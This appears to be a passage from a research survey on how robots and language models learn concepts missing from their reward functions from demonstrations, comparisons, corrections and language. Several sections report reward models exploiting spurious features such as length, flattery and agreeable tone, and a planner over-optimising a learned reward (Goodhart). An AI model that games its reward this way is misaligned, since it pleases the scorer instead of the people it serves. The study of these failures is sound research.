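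One of their examples is a game in which the agent has to guess a secret string of ones and zeros. Suppose the secret is 101 and the agent guesses 111. If it is told only that the guess is wrong, seven strings remain possible, but if it is told that only the middle digit is wrong, one remains. With 20 digits, an agent told only "right" or "wrong" may need about a million guesses, while one told which digits are wrong can work out the answer after a single guess.

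The transfer eluder dimension measures this difference. It is the length of the longest possible sequence of actions in which every action could still hold a surprise. An action can hold a surprise if two hypotheses fit the same feedback on all the earlier actions but predict different rewards for this one. More exactly, an action *a* holds no surprise after a₁, …, aₙ if, for every pair of hypotheses *h* and *h′*,

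Σ (L(aᵢ) − Lmin(aᵢ)) ≤ ε² implies |R_h(a) − R_h′(a)| ≤ ε.

Here L(aᵢ) is the average number the verifier gives *h* for comments generated under *h′*, Lmin(aᵢ) is the lowest average that any hypothesis gets for those comments, and ε is a small tolerance. In the guessing game, the dimension is 1 when comments identify the wrong digits. The number of guesses needed to learn from the reward alone grows as 2 to the power of the string's length.

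Xu and colleagues prove that an algorithm called HELiX can learn from such comments. Their bound on the total reward it loses while learning grows with the square root of the dimension. They also prove that the dimension is never larger than the standard measure for learning from rewards if the comments are informative enough. Comments meet this condition if, whenever two hypotheses disagree about the reward of an action, the verifier can tell them apart, to a corresponding degree, from comments on that action. Under this condition, learning from language is no harder than learning from rewards. It is much faster in problems like the guessing game, where one comment rules out hypotheses that would otherwise take many trials to eliminate, but there is no theorem that it is always faster.

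Another example compares four kinds of feedback. The agent must find a correct chain of L reasoning steps, with S options for each step. The last column shows the formulas' values for three steps with four options each, leaving out constant factors.

| Feedback | Dimension grows as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole chain is right | S^L | 64 |
| Where the first mistake is | S · L | 12 |
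| How to correct the first mistake | L | 3 |
| The complete correct chain | 1 | 1 |

A critique that locates the error is far better than a score, a correction is better still, and a demonstration is best. This ranking seems to count against the fourth view. But demonstrations rank highest because the agent faces the same problem every time, so once it has seen the answer it has nothing more to learn. A user who demonstrates the right path across one table likewise solves the problem for that table. To carry coffee in other rooms, the robot needs to know why the user chose that path, and the ranking doesn't measure whether feedback teaches it this.

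Xu and colleagues also tested a language-model version of HELiX on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, where it scored higher than a simpler prompting method. Both methods received the same feedback, so these experiments don't compare comments with scores.

### Naming one difference at a time

An older paper, *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018), shows why letting people name features can help even when an agent already has a huge number of them. In its example, a learner that sorts animals into classes sees a seahorse and calls it a mammal, like the horse it saw earlier. The teacher replies that it is a fish and names one difference, that seahorses live in water. This feature only has to separate a group that contains seahorses from a group that contains horses, not all fish from all mammals.

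The learner keeps a list of past examples, each with a rule. When it wrongly matches a new animal to the horse, it adds "doesn't live in water" to the horse's rule. When no rule applies and its default answer is wrong, it starts a new rule with the feature the teacher named. Every mistake therefore adds exactly one feature to one rule. If the animals fall into m groups, the list never has more than m rules, and no rule has more than m features, so the learner makes at most m² mistakes in total.

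This bound doesn't depend on the number of available features, which could even be infinite. In one run with 101 animals and 21 features, the learner made 14 mistakes, although the simulated teacher chose at random among the features that distinguished the two animals. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) proved bounds with the same property for teachers who sometimes make errors.

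A coffee robot could use the same kind of exchange by showing its user the direct path and a similar run they approved the day before. The user might reply, "Yesterday I wasn't sitting there." They only have to explain one difference between the two cases, instead of listing everything they care about.

The result also suggests a way to make gaps rarer. A designer could give an agent an enormous vocabulary of features and rely on people to name the few that matter. When the agent learns from comparisons without explanations, a larger vocabulary gives it more reward functions to rule out, but if people also name the differences behind their choices, the additional features don't lead to more mistakes.

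### What the words have to refer to

All of this work assumes the agent can already compute, or easily construct, whatever the words refer to. Dasgupta and colleagues give their learner access to every feature the teacher might name. Xu and colleagues require the true hypothesis to be among those the agent considers. In *Masked IRL*, the positions of the person, laptop and table are part of the input. FLEX prompts its language model not to use objects or properties that are missing from the scene description, and ALGAE requires a feature that a program can compute from the robot's position relative to other objects.

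FLEX and ALGAE therefore add a feature that the robot's reward lacks, but they compute it from information the robot already has. Before the repair, the reward doesn't measure how close the cup comes to the user. The software already has the positions of the hand and the person, though, and the new feature is a few lines of code that combine them. Many other combinations are possible, and a sentence is a very efficient way to choose among them.

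If the user objects to the whine of the motor and the robot has no microphone, no combination of positions can represent that sound. The danger is that the software substitutes a different concept that it can represent. For example, if a user asks the robot to be careful with their grandmother's cup, the language model might choose the listed property "fragile". The robot would then handle the cup carefully and appear to have understood, but it would treat every wine glass in the house the same way.

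HELiX has a similar weakness. It keeps the hypotheses that fit the comments almost as well as the best one. If none of its hypotheses is true, even the best may fit badly, but the algorithm will still use those that fit least badly. A designer could monitor how well the best hypothesis fits, as Bobu and colleagues do with pushes, but the proofs don't cover the case where every hypothesis is wrong.

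Supporters of the fourth view can reply that large language models have some representation of almost everything people have words for, so an agent built on one will rarely fail to understand what a person is talking about, and the remaining problem is perception. This is plausible for widely shared concerns, such as hot drinks and electronics, but less so for personal ones. The FLEX paper acknowledges that its method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences, and Peng, Li and colleagues say that ALGAE works only where the language model's expectations agree with what the user wants. For example, a user with a waterproof phone may care only about the laptop, but GENERALIZE would protect the phone too.

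Even when the robot can't compute what the user has named, the name is useful because the robot can ask about it. The user could point out the grandmother's cup in a few scenes, or give feature traces for a concept that varies with distance.

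## Does a missing concept leave a trace in what people do and choose?

The first two views depend on nonverbal evidence. If every missing concept left a trace in people's choices and movements, an agent could find its gaps by studying ordinary feedback closely enough, and would need fewer lessons or explanations. Some missing concepts do leave a trace, and an old theorem about inequalities shows which ones.

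### When no weights fit

Each choice again constrains the weights w. The product w · d must be positive, where d is the chosen path's known features minus those of the rejected path. After n choices, the robot needs one set of weights that makes all n products positive.

According to Gordan's theorem, from 1873, such weights exist unless there are multipliers y₁, …, yₙ, none negative and at least one positive, for which

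y₁d₁ + … + yₙdₙ = 0.

If some mixture of the differences dᵢ equals zero, no weights w can make every w · dᵢ positive, because the same mixture of these products would then be positive too, but it equals w · 0, which is zero. Conversely, if no mixture equals zero, the mixture nearest to zero is itself a set of weights that fits every choice.

So the user's choices reveal a missing concept when, added together in the right proportions, they produce no net gain in any feature the robot represents. A user who chooses consistently must then be gaining something the robot does not represent.

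In the simplest case, the user repeatedly chooses between two paths. Both have the same speed, table distance and laptop distance, but one passes farther from the user's body. Each of the robot's hypotheses therefore predicts a 50% chance of either choice, whatever β is. If the user picks the farther path ten times out of ten, the probability of those answers is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024, under every hypothesis.

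This works only because the robot repeats the same question. If it asked once about each of ten different pairs of this sort, any list of answers would have probability 1/1024, and the robot couldn't detect that the user had always chosen the path farther from their body. But a user who guessed the first time may repeat that guess, or always choose the video on the left, so the robot would have to shuffle the order and space the questions out.

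The other case is a cycle. The paths below all have the same table distance. The user's weights are the same as in the first example: 1 for speed, 0.5 for laptop distance and 2 for body distance.

| Comparison | Chosen path (speed, laptop) | Rejected path (speed, laptop) | Known difference | Body difference | Gain to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1 | 2, 3 | +2, −2 | +1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 1 | −1, +2 | +1 | 2 |
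| 3 | 3, 1 | 4, 1 | −1, 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 0, 0 | +3 | 6 |

For any two of these choices, some weights explain both, but no weights explain all three. A neural network that used only speed and laptop distance would also fail, because it would have to score (4, 1) above (2, 3), (2, 3) above (3, 1), and (3, 1) above (4, 1). The six paths are all different, so the user isn't being inconsistent. If the choices had formed a cycle among just three paths, no reward function could explain them.

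### What noise does to the evidence

If choices are noisy, any set of answers is possible. In the Boltzmann model, the robot's predicted reward differences for the three comparisons must sum to zero, so the probability of all three answers together is at most 1/8. The robot's best explanation, which reaches that maximum, is that the user chose at random each time.

With β = 1, the user gives these three answers 61% of the time, so the robot would notice the discrepancy after a few rounds. With β = 0.1, the user gives them only 17% of the time, and the robot would need about 260 rounds, or nearly 800 answers, before the difference from 12.5% reached two standard errors.

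Asking the same question repeatedly can distinguish a clumsy user, whose answers will vary, from one with an unlisted concern, who will keep giving the same answer. Situational confidence can't make this distinction.

A robot that fits weights anyway will produce an answer. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that standard training on comparisons converges to the score function whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones. In a simulation, they trained one network on choices that a score function could explain and another on choices that no score function could explain. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, both networks' scores approached the same target. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 7 to 3 percentage points for the first network, but only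 from 10 to 7 for the second.

This remaining error is a trace of the misfit, and more data makes it easier to measure. But detecting it requires repeated answers to the same questions, and a missing concept isn't the only possible cause. Pukdee and colleagues suspect a similar misfit when people produce the better answer by editing the worse one, as they usually do when correcting text.

### Which feedback can produce a contradiction

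| Feedback | What the known features can't explain | Who can bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A cycle, or a steady preference between paths that match on every known feature | Whoever picks the pairs |
| Demonstration | A path whose known features are a weighted average of those of other available paths | Whoever sets up the scene |
| Correction | A push that costs effort but changes no known feature | The user, unprompted |
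| Stop | A stop on one run but not on another with the same known features | Whoever picks the robot's paths |

The entry for demonstrations follows from the theorem, because a demonstration compares one path with all the others. In the first example, negative weights could explain the user's demonstrated path, which had speed 3 and laptop distance 1. Suppose the arm could also have taken a slow path close to the laptop, with speed 2 and laptop distance 1. The demonstrated path would then lie halfway between the slow path and the direct one. The direct path beats it if speed is good, and the slow path beats it if speed is bad. No weights or value of β can give the demonstrated path a probability above one third, so ten such demonstrations would have a probability of at most 1 in 59,049.

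A network could resolve this contradiction by learning that the user likes medium speeds. Only cycles and matched pairs are inconsistent with every function of the known features. Comparisons can therefore provide the strongest evidence of a missing concept, but only if someone chooses the right pairs. A robot that ranks questions by expected information won't choose them.

In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) based an experiment on the kind of conflict in the last row. They trained an agent to catch falling fruit, then moved it to a version of the game in which some fruit was dangerous. The agent had no feature for the type of fruit, so a safe and a dangerous fruit in the same position looked identical to it. A simulated teacher approved of the agent's move in one case and rejected it in the other. A classifier learned from these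 labels to predict blind spots, the situations in which the agent's usual action would sometimes be unacceptable.

The table gives its accuracy at finding blind spots in situations the feedback hadn't covered. A score of 1 means it found every blind spot and raised no false alarms. The strict teacher accepted only the best action, and the lenient one objected only to serious mistakes.

| Feedback | Strict teacher | Lenient teacher |
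|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on the agent's action in random situations | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Corrections while the agent plays | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Demonstrations | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Demonstrations, plus verdicts wherever the agent would have acted differently | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Corrections and demonstrations were about equally informative with the strict teacher, but corrections were clearly better with the lenient one. This is because a good player stays away from bad fruit, so its demonstrations never show what happens near it, whereas the agent walks into those situations and the teacher stops it there. In a second game, an agent that used the classifier to decide when to ask for help also did best after corrections from a lenient teacher, and it asked less often than after plain demonstrations.

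Few studies compare two kinds of feedback on the same planted gap, and this one supports the second view. But the teacher was a program, and the comparison matched the number of labels without matching the effort of giving them. The method also assumes that blind spots tend to occur alongside something the agent can detect. It learns where the agent is likely to go wrong but doesn't learn that fruit comes in two types.

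### How a known feature hides the gap

Now suppose that the user always sits directly behind the laptop, so any path that goes one unit farther from the laptop also goes one unit farther from their body. The robot can fit every choice this user makes by raising its laptop weight from 0.5 to 2.5. More generally, if the hidden difference is always the same weighted sum c · d of the known differences, the user's gain is

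w · d + v(c · d) = (w + vc) · d,

where v is the weight of the hidden feature. The weights w + vc explain every choice perfectly, so by Gordan's theorem no contradiction can arise, however many questions the robot asks. Only the part of the hidden feature that the known ones can't predict leaves a trace. This is why the body-avoiding demonstrations that also spared the laptop looked so convincing to Bobu and colleagues' robot.

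Adding features makes the problem worse. Suppose a person's choices have nothing to do with the k features an agent knows, so that each answer is a coin toss as far as those features are concerned. Unless the differences line up in some special way, the probability that some weights fit all n answers anyway is

2^(1−n) · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, k−1)],

where C(n−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n−1. With two features and ten comparisons, this is 2%. With three features it is 9%, and with ten features it is 100%. A reward model with 4,096 final activations, like one that Nadaf examined, has an even chance of perfectly fitting 8,192 answers that have nothing to do with them, and that is before training changes the activations themselves.

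A network with access to every feature can therefore fit people's choices using the wrong one. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons for each task, the larger cube always had the same colour, so a network could fit them using colour instead of size. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows how often networks that learned from camera images ranked two motions correctly.

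| Task | One task, original colours | One task, colours swapped | Four tasks, colours swapped | Four tasks with reasons, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Push | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Place | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Pull | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

On the pulling task, a network that had perfect accuracy in training chose wrongly 95% of the time after the swap. It had learned colour instead of size, although size was visible in every image. Training on four tasks together helped, probably because the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two.

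In the last column, each comparison comes with a sentence giving a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the sentence into a direction in the network's internal space, and training pushes the network to base its predicted preference on differences along that direction. In a version without images, raising the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 barely helped the networks that learned from comparisons alone. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, accuracy on picking after the swap was 0.78, compared with 0.54 without reasons.

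These results suggest that collecting more comparisons won't reveal the concept, at least when the comparisons all share the same correlation. The evidence that language reveals it is weaker, because software wrote the reasons and always named a feature that had contributed to the preference.

Language models learn from comparisons in the same way. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* reports that reward models exploit features such as long answers, an agreeable tone and flattery. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which simply making answers longer raised their scores considerably.

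Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, explain this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. They call features that matter to people core and the rest spurious. A model can come to rely on a spurious feature because the feature is more common in the preferred answers, and so predicts the choice directly, or because the feature varies together with a core feature and picks up some of its influence. Both causes depend on how the comparisons were produced, so adding more comparisons from the same source doesn't remove them.

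In some training sets, one language model writes all the preferred answers and a weaker one writes all the rejected ones, so any habit that distinguishes the two models predicts which answer is preferred. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that spurious features are more likely in such data than in answers from a large pool of models. In its experiments, training on data from a single pair of models made a model better at telling preferred from rejected answers without a matching improvement in its own answers.

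One remedy is to train the model on ties, which are pairs of answers that are equal in everything the user cares about, even though the model prefers one. Picking the winner of each tie at random lowers the weight the model gives to whatever differs between the two answers. Ties are almost the reverse of matched pairs, where the options are equal in everything the robot knows but the user still has a preference.

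Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, found that ties work best when the model's own preference between the two answers is strong. They trained a small language model to recommend hotels, using data in which irrelevant details such as a building's age were correlated with quality, then reversed the correlation. With 500 ties selected for strong preference, the model chose the better hotel 92% of the time, compared with 75% for 500 ties picked at random. But the researchers made the ties by changing details they already knew to be irrelevant. Ties also only reduce the weight a model gives to a wrong feature, so a model that lacks the right feature must still learn it from another source.

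### A reward that passes its test

Researchers usually test a reward model by checking whether it predicts held-out comparisons. If the model relies on a known feature that correlates with a missing one, the held-out comparisons contain the same correlation, so the model passes the test.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, show how little this check can reveal, even without a planted confusion. One of them judged which clip was better in each of 300 pairs showing a simulated arm trying to open a drawer. A network trained on these judgements predicted held-out ones with 97% accuracy. The arm then planned its movements by generating 256 variations on a policy that could already open the drawer and favouring those the network scored highest. When it favoured them only slightly, it opened the drawer in all 20 runs. When it favoured them strongly, it never opened the drawer,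 and in recorded runs it pulled about ten centimetres short of the handle.

Much of the trouble came from 55 pairs whose members the person couldn't tell apart. When the true reward ranked every pair, the arm opened the drawer in six of ten runs, and it did just as well without 55 random pairs. Without those particular 55, it again failed in every run, so the differences the person couldn't see still mattered.

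Having the same person label the training data and check the network was also risky. The researchers ranked 100 pairs of movements proposed by the arm and used the answers to set how heavily the planner relied on the network. The arm opened the drawer in five of ten runs when the answers came from the person whose labels had trained the network, and in all ten when they came from the other researcher, because the planner then hardly relied on the network. In a separate test with simulated labels, using half of the 500 comparisons on the arm's own attempts raised success from 11 of 20 runs to 8 of 10.

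The network received the simulator's full state, so nothing was missing from its input, and it may have extrapolated badly rather than lacked a concept. The failure still suggests that comparisons gain some of the advantage of corrections when they are about the agent's own attempts.

### Indifference or inattention

An answer of "can't tell" can mean that a difference doesn't matter or that the person didn't see it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu) examines a similar ambiguity in demonstrations. Suppose that in five demonstrations a user tilts a cup by 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 degrees, but moves it past the laptop at distances of 10, 45, 20, 60 and 30 centimetres. The user was evidently controlling the tilt. They may not care how close the cup gets to the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

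Merker and colleagues express this by giving each feature its own β:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …),

where φᵢ is the path's value for feature i, wᵢ is how much the user cares about it and βᵢ is how carefully they attend to it. Only the product βᵢwᵢ affects the demonstrations. A user who doesn't care (w = 0) and one who cares but isn't paying attention (β = 0) behave in the same way, so no number of further demonstrations of this kind can tell them apart.

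Their method treats high variance in a feature as a sign that the person may be ignoring it, and then asks them. In the example, the variance is 0.3 for the tilt and 395 for the laptop distance, but the units differ, so the robot needs a separate standard for each feature. To set one, it simulates demonstrators who pursue the feature and others who ignore it, and records how much the feature varies in each case. It then calculates which set of neglected features best explains the observed variances. A language model first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task.

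The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop," and asks for more demonstrations that focus on that distance. When it learns the weights from the new demonstrations, it assigns a high β to the laptop and a low β to everything else. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

The researchers first tested this with a simulated arm that carried coffee and had four features: distance to the laptop, the table and a person, and how upright the cup was. A simulated user gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the features, then up to five more on request. The method recovered a better reward than asking about randomly chosen features did, whichever single feature the user had ignored, and it came close to a version that was given the missing feature. It also did better with two ignored features, though by an amount that depended on the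 pair. The advantage remained when the researchers added distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, which the language model had to filter out. When the user ignored the table, the reward was already good at the start, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to stay low.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without comment, performed its current best motion first, or named the feature it was uncertain about. In each condition, each person gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, for a total of 216. On a scale normalised by the range of possible rewards, naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021, while the other two conditions made it worse by 0.018 and 0.016 (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001).

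The gain depended on how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When it treated them all alike, the reward got worse by 0.017 even after the robot had named the feature. When the researchers applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. So the question seems to have helped mainly by telling the robot what the person was attending to, and less by improving the demonstrations, in which the average distance to the named object hardly changed.

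People followed the request but became less careful about the other features. They also interpreted it differently. When the request read "Uncertain about distance to the laptop", some showed a safe working distance and others stayed as far away as possible, so the distances varied more from person to person than in the other conditions. Naming the feature did not significantly change reported workload. Five people preferred having the feature named, five preferred to see the robot's motion first, and two preferred no guidance.

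The study didn't test detection with people, because the robot always named the right feature. More importantly for concept gaps, the robot can compute variance only for features on its list. If the coffee-shy user changes seats between demonstrations and steers the cup around themselves each time, the cup's distance to the laptop will vary widely, but the robot won't calculate the variance of its distance to the user. It would then ask about the laptop, so the unlisted concept does leave a trace, but one that points to the wrong feature.

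### An experiment that would settle the question

We lack a study that deliberately creates one gap in an agent's concepts and tests every kind of feedback on it, with equal effort from the people giving each kind. In robotics, Ramakrishnan and colleagues come closest, with two kinds of feedback and a simulated teacher. For language models, *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* introduces misleading cues of varying strength and compares training on example answers, on comparisons between answers, and on single answers marked good or bad. It doesn't test edits or critiques.

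In the coffee setting, researchers could remove body distance from everything the robot computes and seat participants beside the arm while it holds a full cup of water, without telling them what to care about. One group would demonstrate, and others would push the arm, stop it, compare recorded runs or describe what was wrong. Each participant would get the same amount of time, including time spent watching. Demonstrations in Merker and colleagues' study took about 16 seconds each, so ten minutes would allow at most about 37 demonstrations, and far fewer comparisons if each required watching two full runs.

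The comparison group would need two versions, one with random pairs and one with pairs matched on the known features. A control group would teach a robot that can compute body distance, because without this group a method that always reports a missing concept would look perfect. The experiment would also need a robot with a fixed list of features and one that learns from images.

For half of the participants, the laptop would stand in front of them, so that a robot avoiding the laptop would also avoid the person. The researchers would then move the laptop across the table and see whether the robot still kept the cup away from the person. The first view predicts that comparisons will catch up given more minutes, provided that some of the pairs separate the laptop from the person. The second predicts that pushes will signal a missing concept soonest and with the fewest false alarms. The third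 and fourth predict that no group will pass the moved-laptop test unless someone has taught or named the concept, so a group that passed without words would be strong evidence against them.

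## Can comparisons of text yield new concepts?

A supervisor who prefers one reply to an angry customer over another gives no reason, but a language model can read both replies and suggest several. If its suggestions are good, the model could use ordinary comparisons of text to name missing concepts, without the supervisor having to explain the choice. Supporters of the fourth view use critiques for this purpose.

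A concept can be missing from the reward but not from the language model. For example, a reward may not depend on whether a reply blames the customer, even though any large language model has the concept of blame. Adding "doesn't blame the customer" to the reward then uses a concept the model already has. If the model lacks the concept too, the comparisons themselves would have to supply it.

### From choices to written principles

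In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this procedure by starting from people's choices and looking for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce those choices.

Suppose the supervisor has compared 100 pairs of replies. The model receives one pair at a time, along with the supervisor's choice, and proposes principles that would explain the choice. The software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. For every pair, the model then records which reply each remaining principle favours, or that the principle is irrelevant.

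| Proposed principle: prefer the reply that … | Pairs it applies to | Agrees with the supervisor | Disagrees | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doesn't blame the customer | 30 | 27 | 3 | +24 |
| is shorter | 95 | 52 | 43 | +9 |
| offers a refund | 6 | 6 | 0 | +6 |

The software ranks principles by their net score, so the blame principle comes first. By default it drops any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of the pairs, which removes the refund principle even though it was right every time it applied. The same default could remove other concerns that rarely come up.

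In this procedure, the language model generates the concepts, and the choices mostly determine which ones are kept. When Findeis and colleagues left out the testing and filtering, performance fell on every dataset they tried.

The researchers first built sets of 30 comparisons around known principles, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The constitutions generated from these sets often came close to the original principles. The researchers then used 648 comparisons from AlpacaEval, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. GPT-4o agreed with people's choices about as often with a constitution as without one. When the researchers reversed every choice, a constitution derived from 65 pairs raised GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed choices on 65 other pairs from 27% to 66%.

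That gain is large, but reversing every choice only changes the sign of the weights and leaves the properties the same. The planted principles also concerned things the model already knew, such as cats. These experiments therefore show that written principles can repair weights and fill gaps in a reward. The principles brought no improvement on the real choices, where an improvement might have revealed a concept that GPT-4o lacked.

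Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested the method with six sets of models on three datasets in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. On average, a language model that judged by the principles reproduced 64.5% of held-out choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Rewriting the weaker principles using counterexamples raised this to only 65.5%.

They also found that the principles don't fully determine a judgement. A majority vote among the principles matched the language model's overall judgement only 73% of the time, because a list doesn't specify what to do when principles conflict. Two models can also apply the same principle differently. When both judged a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73% of the time, compared with about 81% for repeated judgements by one model. In terms of the four steps of repair, a written principle can identify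 a concept, but different models may still ground it differently.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared principles based on people's own reasons with principles inferred from their choices. Participants who saw the principles one at a time expressed no significant preference for either kind. This is some evidence that inferred principles look reasonable to people, though a principle can look reasonable without being the reason for anyone's choice. Findeis and colleagues make the same point about their own method, and add that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well.

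### Finding the features before naming them

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, begin by comparing the two answers in each pair numerically, rather than by asking a language model for reasons. Their software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses such lists using a few features at a time, then learns 32 recurring differences, about four of which are active for any pair.

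A language model names the features only at this stage. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes how the texts differ, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model uses the description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the labels correlate with its activity. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature affects people's choices, controlling for the difference in length.

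"What's In My Human Feedback?" distinguishes measurable preferences, the properties that differ within pairs of answers, from expressed preferences, the properties that predict which answer people choose. In two of its seven datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, participants got the same instruction, to have conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in tone and in whether the model would engage with the question. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and they differed in content, such as environmental issues or practical advice. So the way the answers are generated limits which concepts people's choices can reveal.

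On average, the features improved on guessing by 67% as much as a reward model trained directly on the text. In 60% of 5,000 comparisons with people's written explanations, at least one active feature matched the explanation, compared with 33% for randomly selected inactive features. The method found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as inverse constitutional AI. For example, unlike the older method, it found that users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, had a strong tendency to vote against refusals, often in favour of harmful answers.

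A correct name can still suggest the wrong concept. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that the topic was irrelevant to what people had asked, not that people were against sustainability. A reward that penalised sustainability everywhere would do badly on questions where it is relevant, such as one about solar panels.

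The method also discards an autoencoder feature if GPT-5 can't describe it well enough for another model to recognise, even when the feature captures a difference that matters to people. Those features might be the most interesting ones for someone looking for missing concepts, and a person could look through them.

### What the choices determine

Pukdee and colleagues show that a set of comparisons determines the probability that people prefer one answer to the other, for each prompt and pair of answers they compared. Inferring anything else from the data requires an assumption, whatever method is used to interpret them.

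Researchers usually assume the Boltzmann model, which fits only if each answer can be given a positive score *h* such that the odds of preferring answer *y* to answer *z* are h(y)/h(z). If people prefer A to B at odds of 2 to 1, and B to C at 3 to 1, then under this model they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits, whatever concepts the scores are built from.

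When the condition holds, enough data determine the scores of the compared answers, apart from a constant added to every score for the same prompt. Even then, the data don't determine the concepts behind the scores, because properties that always vary together, as laptop distance and body distance did when the user sat behind the laptop, can produce the same scores.

Sometimes the scores don't even reflect what people value. If one source independently writes all the preferred answers to a prompt and another writes all the rejected ones, the score that training recovers for an answer is

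r(y) = log(p₊(y) / p₋(y)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the two sources write it. An answer that the preferred source writes 40% of the time and the other source 10% of the time gets a score of log 4, or about 1.4, even if people like it for a different reason or don't care about it at all. This gives an exact form to the problem of spurious features.

Pukdee and colleagues also define a measure, connectivity, of how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter later. For two possible score functions f and g, it takes

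(average squared disagreement between f and g about the compared pairs) / (variance of f − g over the answers of interest)

and finds the smallest value over all choices of f and g. Suppose that in each pair the supervisor saw, either both replies blamed the customer or neither did. A function that penalises blame and an otherwise identical one that ignores it agree about every pair but disagree about new replies, so connectivity is zero.

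In a test with real datasets, the researchers trained a simple reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each dataset and measured its accuracy on general instructions. Accuracy was 74% and 75% with two safety-focused datasets. It was 78% with comparisons from Reddit, which had at least four times the connectivity, even though the learned scores were closer together. Another reward model supplied the correct answers, so the test measured agreement with that model and not directly with people.

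Like the robots' choice of questions, connectivity is limited as a check for missing concepts because it compares only functions the learner can represent. If none of those functions responds to blame, connectivity can be high even if blame never varies in the data. In principle, then, varied comparisons can teach a flexible enough network to score answers as people do, but they don't provide a name for what it has learned.

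### Adding criteria during training

A rubric written before training can also lack concepts, and some of these matter only once the model starts to behave in new ways. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that says only this gets full marks, and so does one that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid.

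The method compares eight answers from the model in training with eight from a control, either the model before training or the version from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini reads each pair, lists meaningful differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into new criteria with weights. The software then removes duplicates, leaving about eight criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1-mini scores the answers with the extended rubric.

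People wrote the original rubrics, but no person compares the pairs, approves the additions, or tells o3-mini which answer is better, so the model itself selects which differences to reward.

The table shows results for a small Qwen model. The first two columns give win rates on tests of general helpfulness judged by language models, and the others give accuracy on science and mathematics questions.

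| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 46.4% | 52.4% | 36.2% | 79.9% |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 51.1% | 33.6% | 78.3% |
| Plus criteria from pairs, initial model as control | 54.0% | 55.7% | 37.6% | 80.0% |
| Plus criteria from pairs, previous step as control | 55.0% | 56.5% | 38.1% | 80.5% |

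On these tests, showing o3-mini two answers worked better than showing it one, which supports the idea that contrasts reveal concepts. But the gain of 8.6 points on AlpacaEval shrinks to 2.4 after correcting for answer length. On held-out, human-written rubrics for general questions, the best score with criteria from pairs was 63.2, compared with 62.9 with criteria from single answers and 61.0 with the original criteria alone.

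Rezaei and colleagues also prove a bound on the harm that missing criteria do. It concerns the gradient, the direction in which a training step changes the model:

error in the gradient ≤ S · (sum of the weights of the missing criteria),

where S depends on how strongly the model's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. If the rubric lacks two criteria with weights of 4 and 2, the sum is 6, and adding the first lowers it to 2. The proof takes for granted that the added criterion is one that people care about. If o3-mini instead adds a criterion with a weight of 4 that nobody cares about, the same reasoning gives a sum of 10.

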